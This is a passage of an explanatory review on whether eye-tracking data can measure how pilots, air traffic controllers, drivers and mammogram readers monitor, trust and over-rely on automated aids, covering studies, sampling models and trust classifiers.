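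Their third reason is inattentional blindness, the failure to see something unexpected in plain view while concentrating on a task. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people followed part of the action in a video, and almost half failed to notice an unexpected event such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Mumaw and Billman think something similar can happen when a pilot looks at the flap setting before take-off and sees the value they expect. They give the crash of Spanair flight 5022 as an example. Radiologists have similarly looked at an anomaly in a scan and missed it, and drivers have crashed while looking at the obstacle.

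Mumaw and Billman still see a use for gaze data. A pilot who never fixated an indication was probably unaware of it, although peripheral vision may help in some cases. A researcher has good reason to suspect that the seven pilots with no recorded look at VNAV ALT failed to monitor it, provided the tracker was accurate enough to detect a look at such a small label.

They recommend other measures for what happens after the pilot looks at the display. The best is whether the pilot takes the right action, such as changing VNAV ALT to VNAV PTH. This doesn't fully establish understanding, because a pilot could make the change out of habit, so they would also test knowledge. Researchers can also briefly cover the display and ask for the current mode, but this interrupts the flight, and pilots who expect the question may watch the strip more closely than usual. Questions after the flight avoid the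 interruption but depend on memory.

### Measuring looks around an event

Event-triggered fixations show whether and how soon a person looks at an item after a particular event, which dwell share over a whole flight doesn't show. In a study by Björklund and colleagues (2006), which Sarter summarises, twelve professional pilots flew a simulated trip from Amsterdam to London. The automation changed mode 418 times, either because of a pilot's action or on its own. The pilots looked at the mode strip within 10 seconds after 47% of the changes, looked between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13%, and never visually checked the remaining 40%.

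It made no significant difference whether a pilot or the automation had caused the mode change. This is surprising, because a pilot who has just selected a mode knows there is a change to check. Some pilots may have felt sure the selection had worked, or confirmed it by watching the altitude or speed.

Dill and Young, in *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, found that ten airline crews in a NASA simulator looked at the strip much more often. The pilot flying looked about once every 9.5 seconds. The pilot monitoring, who watches the flight and supports the pilot flying, looked about once every 4.1 seconds. Neither looked more often around a mode change, so the glances seem to have been part of a routine. A pilot who glances at the strip this way has to remember the previous mode to notice a change.

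Dill and Young's comparison could easily have missed a modest increase after each change, because half of its ten-second window came before the change, when there was nothing new to see.

Their experiment also included 28 flights in which another aircraft moved into the crew's path. The navigation display showed the intruder but gave no alarm, as in an omission error. In 13 flights neither pilot mentioned the conflict at first, and in 6 of those they never mentioned it. At least one pilot was looking at the navigation display for about 27% of the time during the conflicts, and looks lasted 3.5 to 4 seconds on average. Dill and Young suspect inattentional blindness. But they measured looks at the display as a whole, so the pilots may have been looking at another part of it. Some may also have noticed the intruder and assumed it was part of the simulation. The type of conflict made a large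 difference. Crews said nothing in six of the seven flights where the other aircraft cut in quickly, but in only one of ten where it converged early.

Neglect latency is the time between looking away from an area of interest and looking at it again. A long gap means the pilot's information may be out of date. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues measured neglect latency for 19 first officers in a Boeing 737 simulator. The captain was secretly working with the researchers and made planned mistakes. In one flight, he asked for a flap setting at about 190 knots, when the limit for that setting was 170. The first officer should have checked the airspeed and waited.

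In that test, some of the pilots who failed had a neglect latency close to zero, because moving the flap lever ended the measurement and they moved it as soon as the captain asked. Without the video, their latencies might have made them seem the most attentive pilots in the group.

Dwell share was more informative. Successful pilots appeared to spend more time on the display that held the relevant information, and they shifted between the main flight screen and the navigation display as the problem changed, while unsuccessful pilots did not. Zaal and colleagues ran no statistical tests on this comparison, had usable gaze data from only 17 pilots and saw few failures in some tests. In the flap test, the mistakes came from a colleague, and a first officer may find it harder to contradict a colleague than a computer.

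### How pilots should scan

Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, reviewed the research and found only a few recognisable patterns in pilots' eye movements, among the basic instruments during manual approaches. Nobody had identified a meaningful pattern for the whole cockpit. If good pilots did look at things in a recognisable order, instructors could teach that order and check it with an eye tracker. Mumaw and colleagues describe monitoring as making sense of a situation, in which pilots use their knowledge to predict what an instrument should show and then look to see whether it does. On this view, the nine pilots could find VNAV ALT alarming only if they expected VNAV PTH.

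Two pilots should ideally divide the work, but Mumaw and colleagues found that they mostly look at the same things. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, suggests that some accidents blamed on inadequate monitoring may have resulted from this parallel monitoring instead. Each pilot could scan diligently while both overlook the same instrument. However, Dolan (2026), in *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots*, reports that Stasch, Hilla and Mack could accurately tell the pilot flying from the pilot monitoring by gaze alone. Small but consistent differences could make this possible even if both pilots spend most of their time looking at the same displays.

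### Eye tracking in pilot training

Simulator instructors sit behind the pilots and can't see where they are looking. The Australian airline Qantas was the first to build an eye tracker into a full simulator for training, according to Sarter, and several other airlines have experimented with the technology. When she completed her report in 2024, she knew of no US airline that used it in training and no airline elsewhere that used it routinely.

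She interviewed representatives of two airlines outside the United States about the obstacles. They mentioned the price, the difficulty of fitting the equipment into simulators and the amount of data that instructors would have to interpret. Head-up displays, which project flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, cause another problem because the tracker's data don't show whether a pilot is reading the projected information or looking through it at the runway.

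In one evaluation, all 15 experienced examiners who tried a replay tool with gaze data had a positive or very positive opinion of it. There is less evidence that training with gaze data improves pilots' performance. Lefrancois and colleagues (2021) gave seven airline pilots feedback on their own scanning and showed them recordings of very accurate pilots. The trained pilots' monitoring and flying during a manual approach improved compared with seven pilots who received no specific instruction. The groups were small, and any kind of extra coaching might have helped. Manual flying also relies on instruments that pilots already watch closely, so the result is only weak evidence about whether such training would help them notice a wrong mode.

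It is also unclear what trainers should aim for. One of the airlines hoped to find rules linked to good performance, such as looking at the airspeed four to seven times during the final approach. Such a rule could identify a pilot who never checks the speed, but a similar rule for the mode strip could have passed all nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and waited for a descent that did not come.

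## Air traffic controllers with a conflict-detection aid

The pilots who missed the VNAV ALT problem were looking at the automation's own label, and in cruise they had little raw data to compare it with. Air traffic controllers can check their aids more easily because their radar display always shows the raw data. Controllers usually keep cruising aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict if their current courses will bring them closer than that.

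A conflict-detection aid projects flight paths ahead and warns the controller of predicted conflicts. If the aid doesn't warn of a conflict, the controller can still find it by comparing the altitudes, headings and speeds on the radar. A controller who overlooks it would be making an omission error.

### Experienced controllers and an unreliable aid

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested a conflict-detection aid with experienced, fully qualified controllers. The simulation was based on Free Flight, a proposal to let pilots choose their own heading, altitude and speed and take primary responsibility for staying clear of nearby aircraft. As the paper describes it, controllers would manage traffic flow and intervene only if the separation between aircraft fell below a certain value.

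According to Metzger's doctoral thesis, *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management* (2001), the proposal was attractive because controllers' mental workload had become the limiting factor in fitting more aircraft into en route airspace. But controllers who only watch the traffic have difficulty stepping in when something goes wrong, so researchers proposed decision aids as a remedy.

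In the first of the two published experiments, the aid was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

The thesis, which appears to cover the same research, describes three simulations in which Metzger also recorded professional controllers' eye movements. She concluded that the eye movements could explain why detection was poorer with the unreliable aid. Presumably controllers looked at the radar less when they expected the aid to find conflicts, and those who looked least tended to miss the conflict.

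Finding that controllers look at the radar less when they have an aid would not link gaze to omission errors, because those who miss the conflict might have looked just as much as those who catch it. To test the link, researchers have to compare these two groups.

### What one missed conflict can show

If the aid fails only once, each controller has only one chance to catch the failure, so luck strongly affects the comparison. Suppose that ten of 20 controllers make 30 fixations a minute on the radar and have an 80% chance of catching a conflict the aid has missed. The other ten make 20 fixations a minute and have a 40% chance. On average, eight of the first group and four of the second will catch it.

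The 12 successful controllers will then average 26.7 fixations a minute and the eight unsuccessful ones 22.5. The true difference between the two habits is ten fixations a minute, but the comparison shows only about four. Even if searching made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the frequent searchers would happen by chance about 8% of the time. A study of this size could easily miss a real effect, and if it did detect one, it would estimate its size only roughly.

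Adding more failures would reduce the influence of luck, but it would also change what the experiment measures. After the first failure, controllers know that the aid can miss conflicts and may start searching the radar themselves. The first failure is therefore the best test of how people behave with an aid they believe to be reliable, and each controller can experience it only once.

Detecting a conflict can also cause extra fixations on the radar, because a controller who notices one will keep looking at the two aircraft. To avoid counting these fixations, researchers can compare all the controllers' gaze during a period that ends before the first of them notices the conflict.

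A fixation on the radar display may also have nothing to do with the conflict. Fourteen aircraft make 91 possible pairs, so a controller could look at the radar constantly without comparing the two in conflict. Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025) used more specific areas of interest, some centred on individual aircraft, in *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*. Their 24 participants, all novices, each worked through six 16-minute radar scenarios. The study was about workload and errors in detecting and resolving conflicts, not reliance on an aid, but the same method would suit an experiment in which an aid fails.

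Fixations on the conflicting aircraft may not show whether a person has noticed the conflict. The review *Eye Behavior During Multiple Object Tracking and Multiple Identity Tracking* describes an experiment by Landry, Sheridan and Yufik in which 14 people with no experience of air traffic control watched 14 moving targets and clicked on those they expected to conflict. The participants detected few of the conflicts and did not fixate significantly more often on the targets they selected than on the others. This result may not apply to professionals, because novices may have to look at every target to rule it out, whereas an experienced controller can quickly dismiss aircraft at different altitudes.

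### How often an ideal monitor would look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the person sampled the display less often than an ideal monitor would have. An operator with several tasks can't watch everything at once, so even one who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. By this standard, finding that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less would not be enough to show that they were complacent.

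To apply this standard, researchers need to know the ideal rate of looking. In the 1960s, the psychologist John Senders proposed a way to calculate it by treating an instrument as a signal and each look as a sample. The rate depends on the signal's bandwidth, W, the frequency of its fastest variation in hertz (cycles per second). By a theorem from communications engineering, 2W samples per second are enough to reconstruct the signal.

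An indicator with a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz needs 0.1 looks per second, or one every ten seconds. Its fastest swing takes 20 seconds to go up, down and back again, so the operator gets two looks at each swing. With longer gaps, the pointer could move away and return without the operator knowing.

The rule also shows when an operator has too many indicators to monitor. Ten such indicators together require one look per second. If each look takes 0.6 seconds, including the eye movement, monitoring them takes 60% of the operator's time. Twenty indicators would take 120%, so the operator would have to neglect some.

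People follow the rule only approximately. TU Delft's *Cyber Ergonomics Sampling Behavior*, a set of lecture slides, gives the formula f = 1.34 f_b + 0.17, where f is the number of looks per second and f_b is the bandwidth. For the indicator above, the formula gives 0.237 looks per second, or one every 4.2 seconds, which is more than twice the rate the rule requires. The formula and the rule give the same rate at a bandwidth of about 0.26 Hz, and for faster signals people look less often than the rule requires. They may look at slow instruments too often because they forget the last reading. They may need fewer looks at fast ones because they notice which way the pointer is moving. In theory, someone who can read both the position and the speed of a signal needs only half as many samples.

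Senders' rule suits a pointer that moves continuously, but it is harder to apply to an aid that works for weeks and then misses one conflict. Such an aid has no bandwidth to measure, and the controller wants to catch a rare event rather than reconstruct a continuous signal. The ideal checking rate then depends on how likely a failure is and how much it matters.

### Reliability, value and effort

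The SEEV model, developed by Christopher Wickens and his colleagues, predicts where people look from four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience is how strongly an item, such as a flashing light, attracts the eye. Effort is how much work it takes to look, which increases if the person has to turn their head or open a menu. Expectancy is how often the person expects to find something new, and value is how much the information matters to the task.

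An ideal monitor would not look at an item just because it flashes, so the ideal rate excludes salience. A reliable aid lowers expectancy, because the controller will rarely find a conflict that the aid has not already flagged. A simple cost calculation, separate from SEEV, shows how much less often the controller should then search.

Suppose each full search of the radar costs 1 unit, because it takes time from other work. Conflicts arise once an hour, and each minute that one goes unnoticed costs 30 units. If the controller searches every T minutes, a conflict waits T/2 minutes on average before the controller finds it. With r unnoticed conflicts per hour, the total cost per hour is:

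C = 60/T + 30r × T/2

The best interval between searches is T = √(4/r) minutes. Without an aid, r is 1 and the controller should search every two minutes. If an aid flags 24 of every 25 conflicts, r is 0.04 and the best interval is ten minutes. The controller then has 1/25 as many conflicts to find but should still search 1/5 as often, because the interval depends on the square root of r. If each minute of delay were 25 times as harmful, the best interval would return to two minutes. Making each search four times as burdensome would double the best interval.

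If an experimenter scores a conflict as missed when the controller has not reported it within four minutes, a controller who searches every ten minutes will catch only 40% of the conflicts that the aid overlooks. An unaided controller who searches every two minutes will score much better. Yet both are monitoring at the ideal rate, given the drawbacks for each of them of searching too often or too rarely. This is the possibility that Moray and Inagaki had in mind.

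### Was the monitoring really too low?

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson tried to apply the ideal standard to real behaviour in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004). They modelled a flight simulation in which participants had several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, so they could compare participants' behaviour with the strategy that had the lowest penalty.

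According to *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This seems to contradict the calculation above, in which a more reliable aid justified fewer searches. But the answer depends on what a late detection costs. In the calculation, every minute of delay cost the same. Suppose instead that delay costs nothing for the first four minutes, after which it is too late and the controller loses 1,000 units. With conflicts again arising once an hour and each search costing 1 unit, the hourly costs are:

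| Search interval | No aid | Aid flags 24 of 25 | Aid flags 99 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 minutes | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 8 minutes | 507.5 | 27.5 | 12.5 |
| Never | 1,000 | 40 | 10 |

The best interval between searches is four minutes, both without an aid and with one that flags 24 of 25 conflicts. It is better to stop searching only when the aid is very reliable, and even then a higher penalty for a missed conflict would make searching the better choice. The penalty for a possible mid-air collision would be very high, so controllers with a fixed deadline have a strong reason to keep searching at the same rate.

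When Bagheri and Jamieson applied their model to data from an earlier experiment, participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency as the cause of the poor monitoring. If people had become complacent because the automation kept working, one would expect their monitoring to get worse.

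Practice is a plausible alternative explanation. The TU Delft slides cite a 1986 work by Moray to support the claim that experienced people are more sensitive to how the signals they monitor behave. Participants in the flight simulation may have begun with a poor idea of how often each task needed attention and then improved. But practice could also have hidden some complacency by making participants more efficient at the other tasks, which would leave more time for the automated one. The trend over time counts against complacency as the whole explanation but doesn't rule out that it contributed.

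In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They argued that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias, and that both result from an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. A controller's habits, the amount of other work and the aid's record of reliability could all influence whether the controller searches the radar, as may trust in the aid.

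With this account, researchers can study an aid's effects by comparing aided with unaided work, as Metzger and Parasuraman did, without first agreeing on an ideal rate. Moray and Inagaki's objection limits what that comparison implies about the controllers, who may have divided their attention sensibly given what they knew about the aid. The objection does not undermine the comparison's practical result.

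If controllers search for conflicts less often than the ideal rate, an air traffic service might reduce missed conflicts through training or reminders. If they already search at the ideal rate and still miss too many, more searching would take time from their other duties, so the service should improve the aid or reduce their workload instead.

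## Gaze as a measure of trust in automation

Air traffic controllers who expect an aid to find every conflict have less reason to search the radar themselves. Many researchers assume more generally that people look less at what they trust. If they are right, an eye tracker could measure trust continuously while a person works.

Researchers now mostly measure trust with questionnaires. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) highlights two, including the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which has 12 items on matters such as the system's reliability and integrity. A questionnaire measures trust only at the moment someone fills it in, and an operator can't stop every few minutes to do so.

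### Trust and verification are different things

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in the usual way, as an attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Verification is a behaviour, and the paper uses a model that distinguishes trust from behaviour, which Mayer and others developed in 1995 for trust within organisations. The model also treats perceived risk as a separate influence on behaviour.

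A pilot may trust the autopilot completely and still read the mode strip after every mode change because the airline's procedures require it. An eye tracker would record more checking by this pilot than by a doctor who distrusts the electrocardiogram software and overrules it without looking.

Some experiments record checking as a separate action. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, participants looked for troop movements with a simulated autonomous system that classified satellite data. They could accept a classification or review it, which showed them three pieces of the satellite data and the system's stated confidence. The system was right 67% of the time in one condition and 84% in the other, and participants were not told these figures. With this design, researchers can count how often someone checks instead of inferring it from the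 person's trust in the system.

### The driving study that compared gaze with reported trust

The best-known test of the hypothesis is *Keep Your Scanners Peeled* (Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues, 2016), in which 35 people rode in a highly automated car in a driving simulator while doing a visually demanding task unrelated to driving. The researchers compared how often participants looked away from this task to monitor the automation with how much they said they trusted it.

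Participants who reported more trust tended to monitor less often. Those whose trust rose during the session also tended to monitor less as it went on. The researchers separately examined trust that came from a person's general disposition to trust automation, from the situation, and from what the person had learned by using the system. They concluded that gaze is a more direct measure of trust than other kinds of behaviour.

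The choice of task probably helped. Drivers couldn't read a screen and watch the road at once, so every look at the road slowed the task on the screen. This gave them a reason to check the road only as often as they thought necessary.

Even a fairly strong correlation between trust and monitoring would be a poor guide to an individual's trust. Suppose the correlation were −0.5 and both were normally distributed. If a researcher picked two drivers at random and guessed that the one who monitored less had more trust in the car, the guess would be right two times out of three, compared with one time in two by chance.

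### Why many studies find no relation

Later studies have not consistently repeated the result. In a systematic review of 22 articles, Lee and Gutzwiller (2025) found that about half reported a significant negative relation between trust and looking, and about half reported none.

If trust and gaze were unrelated, only about one study in 40 would find a significant negative correlation by chance. Eleven out of 22 is far more than chance alone would produce, although researchers who try several gaze measures and report the best one will find significant correlations more often. The studies with no significant result are weak evidence that trust and gaze are unrelated, because a study with 35 participants has only about a 50% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.33. A modest true correlation in all 22 studies could therefore produce a split like the one in the review.

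But the studies also differ in ways that could change the relation between gaze and trust, starting with which area they count looks at. *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving*, by Cai, Demir and colleagues, studied 34 people in a simulated car that drives itself but may hand control back. Higher trust went with more fixation on the displays inside the car. This is compatible with Hergeth's result if trusting drivers look at the displays instead of the road. The same recording may therefore show a negative relation between trust and monitoring if a researcher counts looks at the road as monitoring, but a positive one if they count looks at the dashboard.

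How well gaze measures trust also depends on the second task. A driver talking on a hands-free phone can keep their eyes on the road however much they trust the car, so looks at the road would be a poor measure of trust. A very demanding visual task causes a different problem. *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation* (Sato, 2020) cites work by Karpinsky and others in which participants had to keep a moving target in place while an aid helped them with a separate monitoring task. When the target was harder to control, they looked less at the monitoring task and also reported less trust in its automation. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but the participants may have looked less simply because they had no time.

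Trust questionnaires also differ in content. The 21 questions in *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation* include whether people can rely on the automation to ensure their performance and whether its actions are easy to follow. A driver could find a car's behaviour easy to follow because they have often watched it repeat the same mistake. If gaze is related to the answers on reliability but not to those on clarity, averaging all the answers will weaken the correlation with gaze. Kohn and colleagues add that inexperienced researchers often write their own questions without validating them, so two studies of "trust" may not measure the same attitude.

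Finally, some analyses compare different people and others follow the same person over time. The results can even point in opposite directions, as in this invented example of two drivers who each make two trips:

| Driver and trip | Trust (0–100) | Looks at the road per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Nora, first trip | 50 | 6 |
| Nora, second trip | 70 | 4 |
| Omar, first trip | 70 | 10 |
| Omar, second trip | 90 | 8 |

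Both drivers look at the road less as their trust grows. But Omar trusts the car more than Nora does and also looks at the road more, perhaps because he was taught to keep his eyes on it. A researcher who compared the drivers' averages, or put all four trips into one correlation, would find that higher trust goes with more looking at the road.

Following people over time removes such differences in habit, but it can show whether gaze changes with trust only if their trust changes. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, drivers repeatedly used a reliable system that automated part of the driving. Their trust rose slightly in the early sessions and then stayed fairly stable, so there was little change in trust to compare with later changes in gaze. The system failed at the end of the last drive, and two of the 22 drivers hit the obstacle. Such a failure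 would probably change trust much more than another uneventful drive, so an experiment that continued after it would better test whether gaze changes with trust.

### Trust and unpredictable gaze in a multitasking experiment

Trust might affect more than how often people look. In *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026) examined whether trust is related to how predictably people move their gaze between tasks. They reanalysed data that Sato and others collected with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer simulation of a pilot's tasks.

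*Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* (Cui, Sato and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with this battery, possibly the same one. Forty undergraduates did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target inside a square, followed spoken instructions to change radio frequencies, and monitored four gauges for malfunctions. A pointer moved up and down in each gauge, and if it hit the top or bottom, the participant had to press a key to correct it.

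An aid for the gauges showed a green light when everything was normal and a red light when it detected a malfunction. In each block, it gave 28 correct warnings and 12 false ones. The gauges showed the raw data, so participants could check a red light by looking at whether a pointer had reached the end of its scale.

Yamani and colleagues distinguished three kinds of trust, which Kohn and colleagues explain:

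- Performance-based trust concerns how well the automation does its job. For this aid, it would depend on how often the red light is right.
- Process-based trust concerns how the automation works, such as whether its method of detecting malfunctions seems sound.
- Purpose-based trust concerns why its designers built it and whether that matches what the user wants.

Yamani and colleagues found that participants with more performance-based trust moved their gaze more randomly, as measured by entropy. They found no such relation for process-based or purpose-based trust.

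The direction is surprising because the simple hypothesis implies that more trust should go with lower entropy. Someone who trusted the aid enough to ignore the gauges would mostly look back and forth between the other two tasks, which is a predictable pattern. Perhaps participants who believed the red light would alert them felt free to look around, while those who doubted it kept to a strict routine.

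The difficulty of the other tasks is another possible explanation. Cui and colleagues found that entropy fell from 0.23 to 0.19 when the target was harder to control, presumably because participants had to keep their eyes on it. Karpinsky's participants reported less trust under the same kind of load. If a heavy load lowers both entropy and trust, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Differences in skill could have the same effect, since a participant who is good with the joystick has more time to look around and may also benefit more from the aid. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare people under equal load and account for how well they controlled the target.

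Only performance-based trust was related to gaze, which makes some sense. Participants saw dozens of warnings and could learn from the gauges which ones were false, but they had little evidence about the aid's method or its designers' intentions. Their answers about these may have reflected general attitudes to technology. However, finding a correlation for one kind of trust and not for another doesn't establish that the two correlations differ, particularly in a small sample.

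The result is also weak evidence about verification. Cui and colleagues drew one area of interest around each task, so the warning light and the gauges were in the same area. A participant could have checked every red light against the gauges without producing a transition. If Yamani's team used the same areas, their measure shows how people moved between tasks but not whether they checked the aid.

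### Estimating trust with machine learning

Some researchers combine many gaze measures in a computer model that estimates trust. In *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (2024), ten people monitored a map of moving aircraft and other targets. An automated aid displayed an alert when it identified a suspicious target as approaching a key area, and the participant accepted or rejected the alert. Each participant made 30 decisions at each of four levels of aid reliability, from 50% to 90%, and knew the level beforehand.

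Participants rated their trust after every six decisions, so the researchers had no rating for most of them. They filled the gaps with a formula in which trust depends on two running scores:

trust = α / (α + β)

A correct result from the aid increases α, and an error increases β. The researchers estimated the starting scores and the size of the increases from the ratings. Suppose α is 6 and β is 4, so trust is 6/10, or 0.60. If a correct alert adds 1 to α, trust rises to 7/11, or 0.64. If an error instead adds 2 to β, trust falls to 6/12, or 0.50. Errors have the larger step in this example because earlier studies found that people lose trust faster than they gain it.

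The researchers then converted trust to a score out of 100 and compared it with the aid's reliability. They labelled trust as calibrated if it was within 5% of the reliability, as over-trust if it was above that range and as under-trust if it was below it. With an aid that is 80% reliable, scores from 76 to 84 count as calibrated. But at that reliability, the formula's estimates were typically off from participants' actual ratings by almost seven points, enough to move someone from the middle of the calibrated range into over-trust or under-trust. A questionnaire score of 80 also doesn't mean a person thinks the aid is right 80% of the time.

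A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, learned to predict these labels from eye movements. It identified 88% of under-trust cases but only 51% of over-trust cases, and it misclassified most of the other over-trust cases as calibrated trust. This is a serious weakness for preventing automation bias, because over-trusting users are the most likely to accept a wrong alert.

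These figures may also be too optimistic for a new user. The researchers trained the model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, and they describe no test on people who were not in the training data. If the same ten people contributed to both parts, the model could have learned to recognise individuals. For example, if one participant had unusual eye movements and over-trusted the aid in most sessions, the model could classify that person easily, but the pattern it learned would not help it classify someone new. A fairer test would train the model on nine people, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until each person had been left out once.

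Another approach is to build a separate model for each user. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* cites work by Lu and Sarter that compared models of individuals with models of groups. A personal model can use someone's individual habits, but that person first has to answer trust questionnaires while an eye tracker records them.

In either case the questionnaire sets the standard. *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses drivers' ratings as the ground truth, the correct answers that other measurements should reproduce. A model trained this way will also reproduce any systematic errors in the ratings. In the alarm study, most of the labels came from a formula instead of ratings. The formula lowered trust after every error by the aid, so the model may partly have learned how people's eyes move just after an alert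 turns out to be false.

A model may also fail when the stakes change. *Evaluating the Effects of Consequences of Error on Trust in AI-Aided Task* (2025) is an eye-tracking experiment with 35 participants on how the consequences of a mistake affect trust in AI. People might check an aid more when a mistake would be costly, even if they trust it as much as before. A model trained on a low-stakes task would then classify the extra checking as distrust. An average difference between conditions wouldn't show that a model can estimate a new person's trust. To test that, researchers would need to train the model on some participants and test it on others.

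Estimating trust may be unnecessary if the aim is to prevent errors. Resulbegoviq and colleagues recommend testing whether repeated checking of an AI's response predicts calibrated reliance, which means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The alarm study had already collected the kind of data this test requires, since the researchers knew which alerts were false, which ones each participant had accepted and how their eyes had moved beforehand.

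## Mammogram readers with AI prompts

Breast screening is a good place to test whether gaze predicts misplaced reliance, because biopsies and follow-up eventually show which women had cancer. Radiologists examine mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. An AI system can mark suspicious regions and score each one. A radiologist makes an omission error by overlooking a cancer that the AI did not mark, and a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark.

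Radiologists also miss cancers without AI. According to Jessie Gommers's thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (2026), the Dutch screening programme finds more than 6,300 breast cancers a year, and doctors diagnose another 2,200 within two years of a negative result. Many of these were invisible at screening, but researchers have classified roughly 14% to 35% of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds as missed.

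The potassium screen showed the recommendation and the blood table in separate panels. An AI mark on a mammogram lies on top of the raw data, so a radiologist who looks at the mark also looks at the tissue under it, and researchers can't count cross-checks between the two. Instead, they measure how much of the breast the radiologist looks at and how long the radiologist looks at the lesion, the patch of abnormal tissue.

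### Sorting missed lesions by gaze

Radiology had a method for studying misses long before AI. In 1978, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody used gaze to sort the lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, that radiologists had missed on chest X-rays. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes the three categories:

- In a search error, the radiologist never fixated within 2.8 degrees of the nodule.
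- In a recognition error, the radiologist fixated within that distance for less than 600 milliseconds, and presumably did not pick the nodule out from its background.
- In a decision error, the radiologist fixated there for longer than 600 milliseconds, and presumably noticed the nodule but judged it harmless.

About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. The radiologists had therefore looked at or near about 70% of the nodules they missed.

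The categories suggest different remedies. A mark on the image should help a radiologist who never looked at the nodule. It may do less for one who has already studied the spot and dismissed it, although a high score could make them reconsider.

The method is weak because it uses viewing-time thresholds to infer mental events that nobody observed. An 800-millisecond look counts as a decision error under the 600-millisecond rule but as a recognition error in Gommers's research, which used 1,000 milliseconds. A radiologist can also spend a second looking near a nodule while examining the rib beside it.

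The distance threshold is just as uncertain, because the area in which people can detect a lesion depends on the image. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, gives a useful field of view of 5 degrees for chest X-rays and 2.7 degrees for CT scans, which show the body in slices. The larger field has more than three times the area, so researchers who used it for CT would credit radiologists with seeing a good deal of tissue they probably could not have assessed.

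### Older computer marks and a gorilla

Computer-aided detection (CAD) placed marks on mammograms from the 1990s onwards. Early studies were promising, but several large studies found that CAD increased false alarms without finding more cancers. In 2012, Trafton Drew and colleagues tracked the eyes of people searching with and without CAD marks. According to Gommers, the people using CAD searched a smaller area. A later experiment by Klein and others found that CAD improved performance while reducing eye movements and search time. So a narrower search can accompany better results, at least when the marks are mostly right.

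In Drew's best-known experiment, from 2013, he and his colleagues asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in five CT scans without an aid. In the last scan they inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, that faded in and out over five slices. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the 24 did not report it, although the eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

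This is a problem for Kundel's third category. If a radiologist's eyes had rested on the gorilla for more than 600 milliseconds, the method would have recorded a decision to dismiss it, even though the radiologist probably hadn't noticed it. Radiologists are looking for lesions, not gorillas, but *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, which found five radiology papers on the subject, reports that some of the unexpected objects were medically important, such as a large breast mass.

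### Twelve Dutch radiologists and an accurate AI

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tested a modern AI system with twelve screening radiologists. The radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, first without help and then, at least 52 days later, again with the AI. In the second reading, the screen showed the AI's overall risk category when a radiologist opened a case, but its marks and their scores appeared only when the radiologist clicked a button.

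The radiologists rated how suspicious each case was, and their ratings were more accurate with the AI. The chance that a radiologist rated a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen woman without cancer rose from 93% to 97%. Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom they recalled, went from 81.7% to 87.2%, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom they did not recall, went from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant.

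The researchers measured coverage by drawing a circle with a radius of 2.5 degrees around each fixation and calculating how much of the breast the circles covered. Coverage fell from 11.1% to 9.5% with the AI, while the time spent looking at lesions rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. The radiologists took 30.8 seconds per case with the AI and 29.4 without, which was not a significant difference.

The radiologists had some peripheral vision outside the circles, so they could still see some of the breast beyond the 9.5% counted as covered. Wider circles would have given a higher figure. The comparison between the sessions is more informative than either percentage. The radiologists may also have spent some of the extra second on the lesions reading the score printed beside the mark.

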